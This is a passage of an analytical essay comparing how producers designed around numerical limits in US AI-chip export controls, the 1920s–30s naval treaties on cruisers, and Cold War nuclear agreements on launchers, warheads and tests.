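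If the rule limited only computing power, customers could avoid it by buying more of a smaller chip. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. For example, two chips of 250 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 2,300, would nearly match an A100, and each would be well under the 4,800 limit. But each would have a density of 9.2, so the rule would cover them, because it applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

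The bureau also created a lower tier for less powerful chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for any objection. A chip that reached neither tier needed neither a licence nor a notification. The table compares the limits with the specifications of Nvidia's main data-centre chips. Its data rates count only the links between chips.

| | TPP | Density | Chip-to-chip rate (GB/s) | Memory rate (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
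|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2022 limits, both needed* | 4,800 | none | 600 | none | | |
| *2023 upper tier* | 4,800 | none | none | none | | |
| *2023 upper tier, alternative* | 1,600 | 5.92 | none | none | | |
| *2023 lower tier* | 2,400 | 1.6 | none | none | | |
| *2023 lower tier, alternative* | 1,600 | 3.2 | none | none | | |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
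| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Its density of 2.9 is also below the alternative limit of 3.2, because the chip is about as large as an H100 but has less than a sixth of its TPP.

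The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100's, because the export rules no longer limited data rate. Its memory is faster than the H100's, since the rules did not limit memory either. For the H20, Nvidia reduced computing power rather than data rate, which it had reduced for the H800.

The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,285. At the end of 2023, the company introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,708.

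These figures are hard to explain unless Nvidia designed the chips to fall under the export limits. The H800 was essentially an H100 with weaker links, and Nvidia kept selling the unrestricted H100 elsewhere. Nvidia also released each version within months of the limit it avoided, reducing whatever the government had started to measure by just enough to comply.

### What the permitted chips made possible

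DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its R1 reasoning model, on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the whole run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict that training a model like V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The formulas take into account that only a small part of V3 works on each piece of text, which reduces the computing it needs. Many people took the low figure as proof that the controls had failed, or that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to find a way round the usual need for computing. The prediction is evidence against the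 second idea. V3 still needed a great deal of computing, and the H800 supplied it as fast as an H100 would have.

The slower links caused DeepSeek trouble. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters among many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek wrote low-level code to run communication and computing at the same time, and assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication. It also limited how many servers each token could reach. Some of this work might have been worthwhile on H100s too, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the rule.

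The size of the cluster probably mattered more. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* notes that companies such as Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba had deployed clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. A year after V3, DeepSeek reported that its successor, V3.2, had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

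DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the 2023 rule banned sales to China of H800s, the chips in its cluster. The rule could not recover chips that were already in China, which will stay useful for years. A twelve-month gap in the rules can therefore have effects that last much longer.

The H20 was a much weaker training chip, and matching the computing speed of DeepSeek's cluster would have taken about 13,700 of them. It was better suited to inference. A chatbot usually writes an answer one token at a time and reads the active parts of the model from memory for each token, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. The H20's memory was about a fifth faster than the H100's. As developers began to rely more on computation when models are used, the H20, which the export limits did not cover, became more valuable even though its specifications had not changed.

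### From limits to licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits did not cover these features. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

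Each earlier formal revision had tightened the limits, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, loosened them. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still need a licence to go to China, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has six to seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same TPP as the H800, which the government barred from export to China in 2023.

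The new limits are close to the specifications of existing chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory rate of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia had earlier designed chips to fall just below the limits, but this time the regulator seems to have set the limits just above chips that already existed. The rule also makes it harder for manufacturers to design new chips to fit the limits, because a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A chip that a manufacturer designs later to score 20,999 would not qualify.

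Several other conditions do not depend on the chip's design. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications, and the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. These conditions limit the total amount of computing sold, which the earlier rules never did, so under the 2023 limits a Chinese company could make up for weak chips by buying more of them.

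### Renting chips abroad

A company in China can use an American chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. The bureau's October 2023 rule cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and of others using data centres outside China. The rule required a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. It did not require one for a Malaysian or Singaporean company that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers. The bureau only asked cloud companies for comments on further rules.

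After January 2026, officials would judge each application to send H200s to a Chinese company in China on its merits, but they still presumed refusal if the same company wanted the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. If the company rented the chips there from someone else, the bureau's rules had no explicit requirement covering the rental.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the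 National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 757 chips as fast as the H100. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million, so a company renting a cluster like that would be well over the threshold. But 757 chips could do the same amount of computing in about five months instead of two, if they worked as efficiently.

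A customer might also rent 757 chips in each of several places. The rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. A single training run across several sites would probably make them linked, but answering users' requests need not, because each site can do that alone. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It published that advice on the day the rule took effect, so operators may already be redesigning their data centers, as chipmakers have redesigned chips.

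The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show each user. Large online retailers and social media companies need thousands of chips for this, and many of those chips could also train a language model. A data centre that switched from recommending to training would need a licence, but this could be enforced only if someone noticed the switch.

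For the first time, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American. The bureau cites the risk of diversion, which includes smuggling, a breach of the existing rule rather than lawful avoidance. Many companies had treated renting as lawful avoidance, but that is now in dispute, and it might turn out to have been a breach. Morrison Foerster calls some of what the bureau says about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

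Chinese companies can still rent some chips abroad, because officials will consider licence applications case by case and computing below the threshold needs no licence.

### Did redesign defeat the controls?

The controls are meant to limit how much advanced computing reaches Chinese developers, so harm is measured here by that amount. None of the versions Nvidia made for China did more computing than the chip it replaced, so switching to them could reduce the rule's benefit but could not make things worse than having no rule.

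For about a year, the A800 and then the H800 removed most of that benefit. Customers got the full computing speed, and DeepSeek showed that good engineering could overcome much of the remaining handicap. The 2023 limits restricted training more effectively, but they restricted inference poorly. To do the same training computation with H20s, a developer needed nearly seven times as many chips, plus extra servers, electricity and networking. Some companies then avoided the chip limits altogether by renting, but only for as much computing as foreign data centres would sell them. Together, these gaps greatly weakened the policy, but it still seems to have left at least one leading Chinese developer short of computing. DeepSeek says a lack of chips is holding it back, though it may have its own reasons to say so.

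The case for the controls would be weaker if they also led China to build chips that it would not otherwise have built. Most American limits do not cover chips designed and made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend, and Washington could not restrict their sale within China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and argued that the controls were helping its competitors. Nvidia wants to sell more chips there, but the concern is reasonable.

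China was trying to replace American chips long before 2022, so the controls did not cause all of that effort. The 2022 rule also restricted the machines and technical help that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, which slows the move to domestic products. Without the limits on machines, buyers could have switched much more easily to Chinese chips, which American officials cannot bring under the export limits by redefining the covered category.

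## Warship limits and the growth of cruisers

In the 1920s the largest navies designed cruisers to the exact limits of a treaty, much as Nvidia later designed chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty in Washington in February 1922 to stop a battleship-building race that none of them was keen to pay for. Japan's naval spending had almost tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of the naval conferences.

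### What the Washington treaty capped

The naval treaty printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) set total tonnages for "capital ships", meaning battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with guns of battleship size). The United States and Britain could each eventually have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate totals.

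Almost every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns no wider than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of these ships as it liked. The most important ships in this excluded category were cruisers, which scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant ships. By the First World War a cruiser usually displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, so the limit left plenty of room for growth. The treaty also did not count fuel in a ship's tonnage, which suited navies that wanted to cross the Pacific.

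The delegates had discussed capping the smaller ships too. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a limit on each ship instead, on the advice of the navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers. The limit was just high enough to allow Britain's new Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns.

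### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

When the five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, none of them had a modern cruiser of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13, Japan had eight under way or planned, and the United States had authorised eight and started two. These counts come from Braisted (1991), *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a historian's lecture on the American side of the negotiations. Official British figures from February 1927 are a little lower, with 11 under construction for the British Empire and six for Japan, according to the record of Parliament's debates (Hansard, 1927). France and Italy eventually built seven 8-inch cruisers each.

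The big navies also stopped building cruisers with smaller guns. In July 1930 a minister told Parliament that since 1918 Japan had laid down (started building) 13 cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches, the United States eight, France and Italy four each, and Britain none (Hansard, 1930). The American ships all dated from before the treaty and the Japanese ones from 1922 or earlier, so every cruiser that the three largest navies started from 1923 to 1930 had 8-inch guns.

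New cruisers grew in size and firepower, but the total number of cruisers did not rise. Britain had 112 in 1914 and 51 in 1928, and the United States went from 35 to 32, according to Hansard (1928). Navies were scrapping old ships faster than they built new ones.

The General Board wanted a speed of 35 knots, a range of 10,000 miles and 8-inch guns, and designers used whatever weight remained for armour. In the Board's early specifications, the armour consisted of a splinter-proof bridge and a waterline belt to protect the machinery. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor, later called the result "an artificial type" that violated "all tenets of good design". The designers of the first American ship, *Pensacola*, skimped on armour to save weight, but she came out at about 9,100 tons, 900 tons below the limit.

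### From Geneva to London

President Calvin Coolidge told Congress in February 1927 that once competition in battleships was stifled, competition in the uncapped ships was to be expected. He did not believe this competition had begun, though he noted that some powers had laid down large shipbuilding programmes. His message, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France*, proposed a new conference to cap those ships too.

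The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva that summer and failed to agree. The Americans offered a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for themselves and Britain. The British wanted at least 70 cruisers, which the American adviser, Admiral Hilary Jones, calculated would total 600,000 tons. Britain had trade routes all over the world and bases along them, so it wanted many small cruisers and a tight limit on large ones. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large cruisers that could travel far without refuelling. Any rule that separated cruisers by size would therefore favour one side.

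The conference's failure made the gap more tempting only to the United States, which by February 1929 had 23 cruisers with 8-inch guns built, building or authorised. Britain had planned to lay down three cruisers in the year of the conference but postponed two afterwards (Hansard, 1927).

Negotiators then tried to replace the category boundary with a "yardstick" that would have converted every cruiser into a common unit based on its tonnage, age and guns, so that each navy could choose its own mix. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. The General Board objected that the result depended on whatever values someone chose. The final treaty did not use the yardstick, but the idea got the two governments talking again.

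The governments reached agreement in London in April 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, defined a cruiser as any surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, above 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. It split cruisers by whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches, capped the tonnage of both kinds, and also capped destroyers and submarines. The table compares the caps with the programmes the governments gave up, as reported in Hansard (1930) and Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers.

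| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch cruisers built, building or planned before London | 23 | 18 | 12, with more expected |
| 8-inch cruisers allowed | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Tonnage allowed, guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Tonnage allowed, guns up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

Average tonnage per ship is exactly 10,000 for the United States and about 9,800 for Britain, which shows clear bunching at the limit. Japan's average is about 9,000 because its first four 8-inch cruisers were officially only about 7,100 tons each, while its other eight were at the limit.

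France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty. The three powers that did could exceed their caps if a country that had not joined built warships that threatened their security.

### More guns, and smaller ships

The London treaty limited the width of a light cruiser's guns but not their number, and light cruisers could still displace 10,000 tons, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. In 1931 Japan, which already had its 12 heavy cruisers, laid down *Mogami*, a light cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States followed with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns.

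With the Brooklyn class, the light cruiser was clearly no longer a minor ship. Fanning says a 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds and an 8-inch shell 250. A Brooklyn's fifteen 6-inch guns therefore fired 1,500 pounds at once, while the ten 8-inch guns of the heavy cruiser *Pensacola* fired 2,500. The Brooklyn could fire the same total weight by firing five salvos for every three of *Pensacola*'s, and its guns could fire more than twice as fast. The heavier shell still pierced thicker armour, and Fanning finds that ships' logs from the Second World War do not show which gun performed better.

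The caps on total tonnage probably encouraged this crowding. Navies could no longer build any number of cruisers, so a weak one used up scarce tonnage as well as money, and each ton had to carry as much as possible. Japan also designed *Mogami* so that it could later replace her original turrets with 8-inch ones, and it did so in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed.

The London treaty exempted small ships from its limits. Ships of 600 tons or less were exempt unconditionally, while ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, could not exceed 20 knots and carried few guns. A navy that wanted an exempt ship with torpedoes therefore had to keep it to 600 tons or less.

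Japan designed the Chidori class of torpedo boats to fit the treaty's exemption for warships of 600 tons or less. They displaced 535 tons, less than a third of the limit for a destroyer, but carried four torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns, the same size as a destroyer's. Guns and tubes sit high on a ship, and a light hull has little weight low down to balance them. *Tomozuru*, one of the four boats in the class, entered service on 24 February 1934 and capsized in a storm on 12 March. About 100 of her 113 crew died.

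The navy rebuilt the class with smaller guns and half the torpedo tubes. The ships lost two knots, and their displacement rose to 600 tons, exactly the limit for the exemption. The navy also cancelled the 16 boats it had not yet built and ordered a larger class of 840 tons, too heavy for the exemption. It then checked the stability of its other recent ships.

The exemption made sense for the small ships of 1930, which could do little harm. But it gave designers a reason to build small ships that could do much more harm, including *Tomozuru*, which endangered her own crew most.

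### The battleships that nobody built

The treaties' main achievement, however, was stopping the battleship race. The London treaty extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936. Britain built two under an exception, and France and Italy kept limited rights to replace old ones, but the United States did not lay down another battleship until 1937. *Naval Arms Control Wins* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991) uses the treaties as an example of how arms control at sea can benefit every side.

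The race in cruisers involved much smaller ships. A cruiser displaced at most two-sevenths as much as a new battleship, and its guns were half as wide. A 1925 newspaper report in Papers Past put the cost of each new British cruiser at about £3 million, while *Nelson*, one of the two battleships that Britain built, cost about £7.5 million.

Even if the treaty caused all 23 heavy cruisers in the American programme, which is surely too many, they would have come to about 230,000 tons. The American navy got 525,000 tons of capital ships instead of the 820,000 it had hoped for, a shortfall of 295,000 tons. The United States would still have ended up with fewer tons of warship and much less firepower.

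The comparison assumes that the American navy would have got its 820,000 tons, which is doubtful. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions that governments had already made. Since 1919 Britain had budgeted on the assumption that it would not fight a great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister said privately that there was no chance of building the fleet he had planned. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* takes the opposite view, that without the treaty Britain, the United States and Japan would have been in a ruinous contest by the mid-1920s. If a lack of money would have stopped the battleships anyway, the treaty deserves less credit.

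### Would navies have built the cruisers anyway?

Many writers have blamed the treaty for the cruiser race. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) describes the 10,000-ton ship as a type created by the conference that "no navy could subsequently afford to be without". Costlow quotes the British historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. He also cites Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who wrote that Japan meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. One would expect this substitution when a rule caps one size of ship and leaves the next size down free.

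Fanning's evidence suggests that the United States already wanted large cruisers. In 1920, more than a year before the conference opened, an admiral presented the General Board with a plan for ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons. American officers had admired the Hawkins class during the war, and the distances of the Pacific called for large ships. By 1921 the Board favoured 8-inch guns. The limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns then followed the Board's advice, so the United States was building up to a limit it had helped to choose. Coolidge gave a simpler reason for building cruisers in the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 2, 1927* (1927), saying that many American cruisers were old and would soon need replacing.

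Britain is the better test because its navy wanted small cruisers. At Geneva its delegates asked for many of them and a strict limit on cruisers with 8-inch guns. But Britain had laid down no small cruisers since the war and was building 10,000-ton ones as fast as any other navy. The most likely explanation is that an admiral could not send out a 7,000-ton ship that might meet a 10,000-ton one. Once the London treaty had capped large cruisers for all three navies, Britain went back to building small ones.

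The treaty seems to have determined what kind of cruiser everybody built, though it did not create the demand for cruisers. Without it, some navies would have built 10,000-ton cruisers, others would have built smaller ones, and some might have built much larger ones. The historian John Jordan does not think the treaty was disastrous for any of the five countries, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *Warships After Washington*.

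### Why the system collapsed

The London treaty settled most of the cruiser dispute, so cruisers did not bring the system down directly. But the settlement caused political trouble in Japan. The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and the treaty capped its heavy-cruiser tonnage at 60 per cent, although Japan did better in other types. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Extending the cap to cruisers had reopened a quarrel over the Washington ratio. On the day that Japan accepted that ratio, Costlow relates, one senior naval officer shouted through tears that for him the war with America started then.

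Fanning gives several other reasons. The Depression made shipyard jobs more valuable to politicians, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria made its neighbours and rivals less willing to disarm. Nobody could reliably check a ship's tonnage, and by 1933 British and American delegates suspected Japan of cheating. The delegates in London had also paid little attention to aircraft carriers, which became the most important warships of the next war.

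According to its publisher's description, Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that also settles political disputes from arms control that only limits weapons. At Washington, the five powers had also signed agreements on China and the Pacific. The London agreement dealt almost entirely with ships and provided no means of settling the dispute over China when it returned.

Costlow thinks the treaties did harm even while they held. American politicians put off building ships the treaties allowed, partly because they expected the next treaty to limit those ships, while Japan built steadily. In 1941 this left Japan with a temporary advantage in the Pacific and a reason to attack before losing that advantage.

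In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a replacement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but addressed both loopholes in the London treaty. It lowered the exemption for small craft from 600 tons to 100, and until 1943 signatories could not lay down an 8-inch cruiser or any cruiser above 8,000 tons. Another *Mogami* would have broken these rules, but Japan had not signed the treaty.

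## Nuclear limits: launchers, warheads and underground tests

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a five-year interim agreement in Moscow. It was the first agreement to cap American and Soviet long-range missiles, and it limited launchers but not warheads, just as the London naval treaty had limited the width of a light cruiser's guns but not their number.

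A launcher is a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. The *Interim Agreement on Certain Measures* forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to start building silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this held the Americans to 1,054 silos and the Soviets to 1,618. The Americans could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviets up to 950, if they dismantled older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

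### One missile, several warheads

Early missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. After the main rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one at a time and changes its speed and direction slightly between releases, so each warhead falls on a different target. A country with MIRVs can multiply its warheads without building more launchers.

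The table adds together land-based and submarine missiles, using figures from Norris and Cochran (1990), in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 5,768 | 2,266 | 2,227 |
| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 2,400 | 4,948 |
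| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

From 1972 to 1985, the United States slightly reduced its launchers but nearly doubled its missile warheads. Soviet launchers rose by 16 per cent, mostly because the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. The number of Soviet warheads grew more than four-and-a-half-fold.

The Soviet warhead figures are rough. Norris and Cochran assumed that each Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could, or as many as treaty rules attributed to it, though they thought it unlikely that every missile did. Unclassified Pentagon estimates, which include bombers, were lower for both sides. For the start of 1981, they were 9,000 warheads for the United States and 7,000 for the Soviet Union, compared with Norris and Cochran's totals of 10,608 and 7,480. Both sets of figures show the same steep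 rise.

### Why the agreement left MIRVs out

The United States began work on missiles carrying several warheads each (MIRVs) well before it signed any limit on launchers. President Lyndon Johnson approved the MIRV programme in January 1965, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history drawn from American archives. Officials justified it as a cheap way to add firepower and a precaution against Soviet missile defences, since enough warheads can overwhelm any number of interceptors. The first flight test took place in August 1968. The first land-based missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine carrying them deployed in March 1971.

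American missile warheads rose from 1,700 at the end of 1969 to 3,108 at the end of 1971, before any freeze on launchers. The freeze cannot have pushed the Americans towards MIRVs, because they had kept 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes since 1967. It may have pushed the Soviet Union towards them, since it was still building launchers quickly. But the CIA had noticed the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969, so the freeze could at most have sped it up.

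American officials knew they were leaving a gap. In the summer of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, warned the National Security Council that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He proposed "Stop Where We Are", a programme that would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences.

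Smith's case depended on timing. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so each side could check a ban on testing from outside. Once the tests were finished and the missiles were in their silos, the only way to tell whether a missile had MIRVs was to open it up. A ban would be easy to check only if the two governments agreed on it before the tests were complete.

Nixon would not let Smith put the proposal to the Soviets. But Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to refuse. The American offer covered testing and deployment but not production, and required inspectors on Soviet soil. The United States had already tested its MIRVs, so a ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind. The Soviets rejected inspections and proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them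 catch up. According to Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk post *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), the American conditions also included limits on Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

Kieninger considers 1969 a unique chance to stop the race, but concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1983 that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered Kissinger joking that it was smart of the Soviets to suggest banning something they did not have.

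The need to overcome missile defences also turned out to be a weak explanation. At the same summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which severely limited such defences. MIRVs had lost much of their official purpose, yet the United States went on installing them, and the arms race "didn't skip a beat", according to a 2016 post on Arms Control Wonk. A bigger reason was probably that MIRVs gave Washington a lead in warheads that the agreement on launchers protected. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 permitted American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side.

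### What the extra warheads changed

The number of warheads mattered partly because MIRVs made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker wants to aim two warheads at every enemy silo in case one fails. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles and has only half that many. If each carries ten, 200 missiles are enough, and the attacker has 800 left. Each side then has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles on the ground.

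Smith's agency had made a similar calculation in 1969, estimating that 400 large Soviet missiles could eventually deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against the thousand or so American silos. By the end of 1983 the Soviet Union had 308 missiles of the largest type, each with up to ten warheads, for a total of up to 3,080. According to an official Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred such missiles could have destroyed the American land-based force in a surprise attack. The researcher Pavel Podvig, working from Soviet records, has since disputed this, arguing that the missiles were less accurate than American intelligence believed. American submarines at sea would also have survived, though that may not reassure a frightened government enough to wait.

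It is harder to say whether the agreement itself did harm. The Soviet Union had been adding 200 to 300 land-based and submarine missiles a year. Five more years at that rate would have added 1,000 to 1,500 launchers, many of which it could later have fitted with MIRVs. Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might well have had more warheads. But unlike Smith's proposal, the agreement did nothing to prevent the growth in warheads that took place.

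In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he should have considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decisions were being made. He testified in 1979 that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. But Krepon notes that Kissinger had explained the coming threat to American silos in a memo to Nixon in July 1970. If so, he had foreseen the consequence and decided that the advantage was worth it, perhaps because he expected it to last beyond 1974, when the Soviets began deploying their own MIRVs.

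### Counting warheads

Negotiators spent the next two decades moving the limit from launchers towards warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, kept an overall limit on launchers and bombers but added a lower limit of 1,200 for missiles with MIRVs. It also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

This required a rule for deciding which missiles had MIRVs. Norris and Cochran list versions of the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with several warheads and others with one. A government could have claimed that a silo held the single-warhead version, and no satellite could have disproved it. The solution was to classify missiles by their flight tests. *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues* (Kissinger, 1975), a White House briefing paper, reported a "major move" by the Soviets, who had agreed on how to count missiles tested both with and without MIRVs. Under SALT II, any missile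 of a type that had flown with MIRVs counted as having them, whatever it carried, so there was little to gain from relabelling.

Negotiators also had to define how to count the warheads in a test. By 1 May 1979 the American Trident missile had released at most seven warheads in flight, so they recorded it as a seven-warhead missile, although it was designed for eight. If they had counted simulated releases, as they did for later tests, they would have recorded eight.

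The United States never ratified SALT II, but for some years both countries largely observed its limits. In 1985 the US Navy took the submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service because a new submarine would otherwise have put the country over the ceiling for missiles with MIRVs. Reagan abandoned the limits the next year. The limits had left room for many more warheads, since 1,200 missiles with ten warheads each would carry 12,000.

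START, which the two countries signed in 1991, directly limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could visit bases to check the numbers. The Soviet government had refused such inspections in 1970 but accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev, which made counting warheads practical.

START counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert carried about 22 weapons on average. The negotiators discounted bombers on purpose, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack. Any shift from missiles to bombers would have made a first strike less likely. The rule was also convenient for the United States, which had far more bomber weapons than the Soviet Union.

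### Moving tests underground

An earlier treaty drew its boundary by where a nuclear explosion took place. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. A small underground explosion can resemble an earthquake, and the Soviets offered at most three inspections a year when the Americans wanted at least seven.

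Public fear of fallout had done much to bring the governments into negotiations. Researchers in St Louis had collected baby teeth and measured their strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body takes up like calcium. According to Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*, levels were 50 per cent higher in the 1960s than in the 1950s, although the city is far from the Nevada test site.

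The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) gives yearly figures for each country's later nuclear tests. "Above ground" here includes a few underwater tests.

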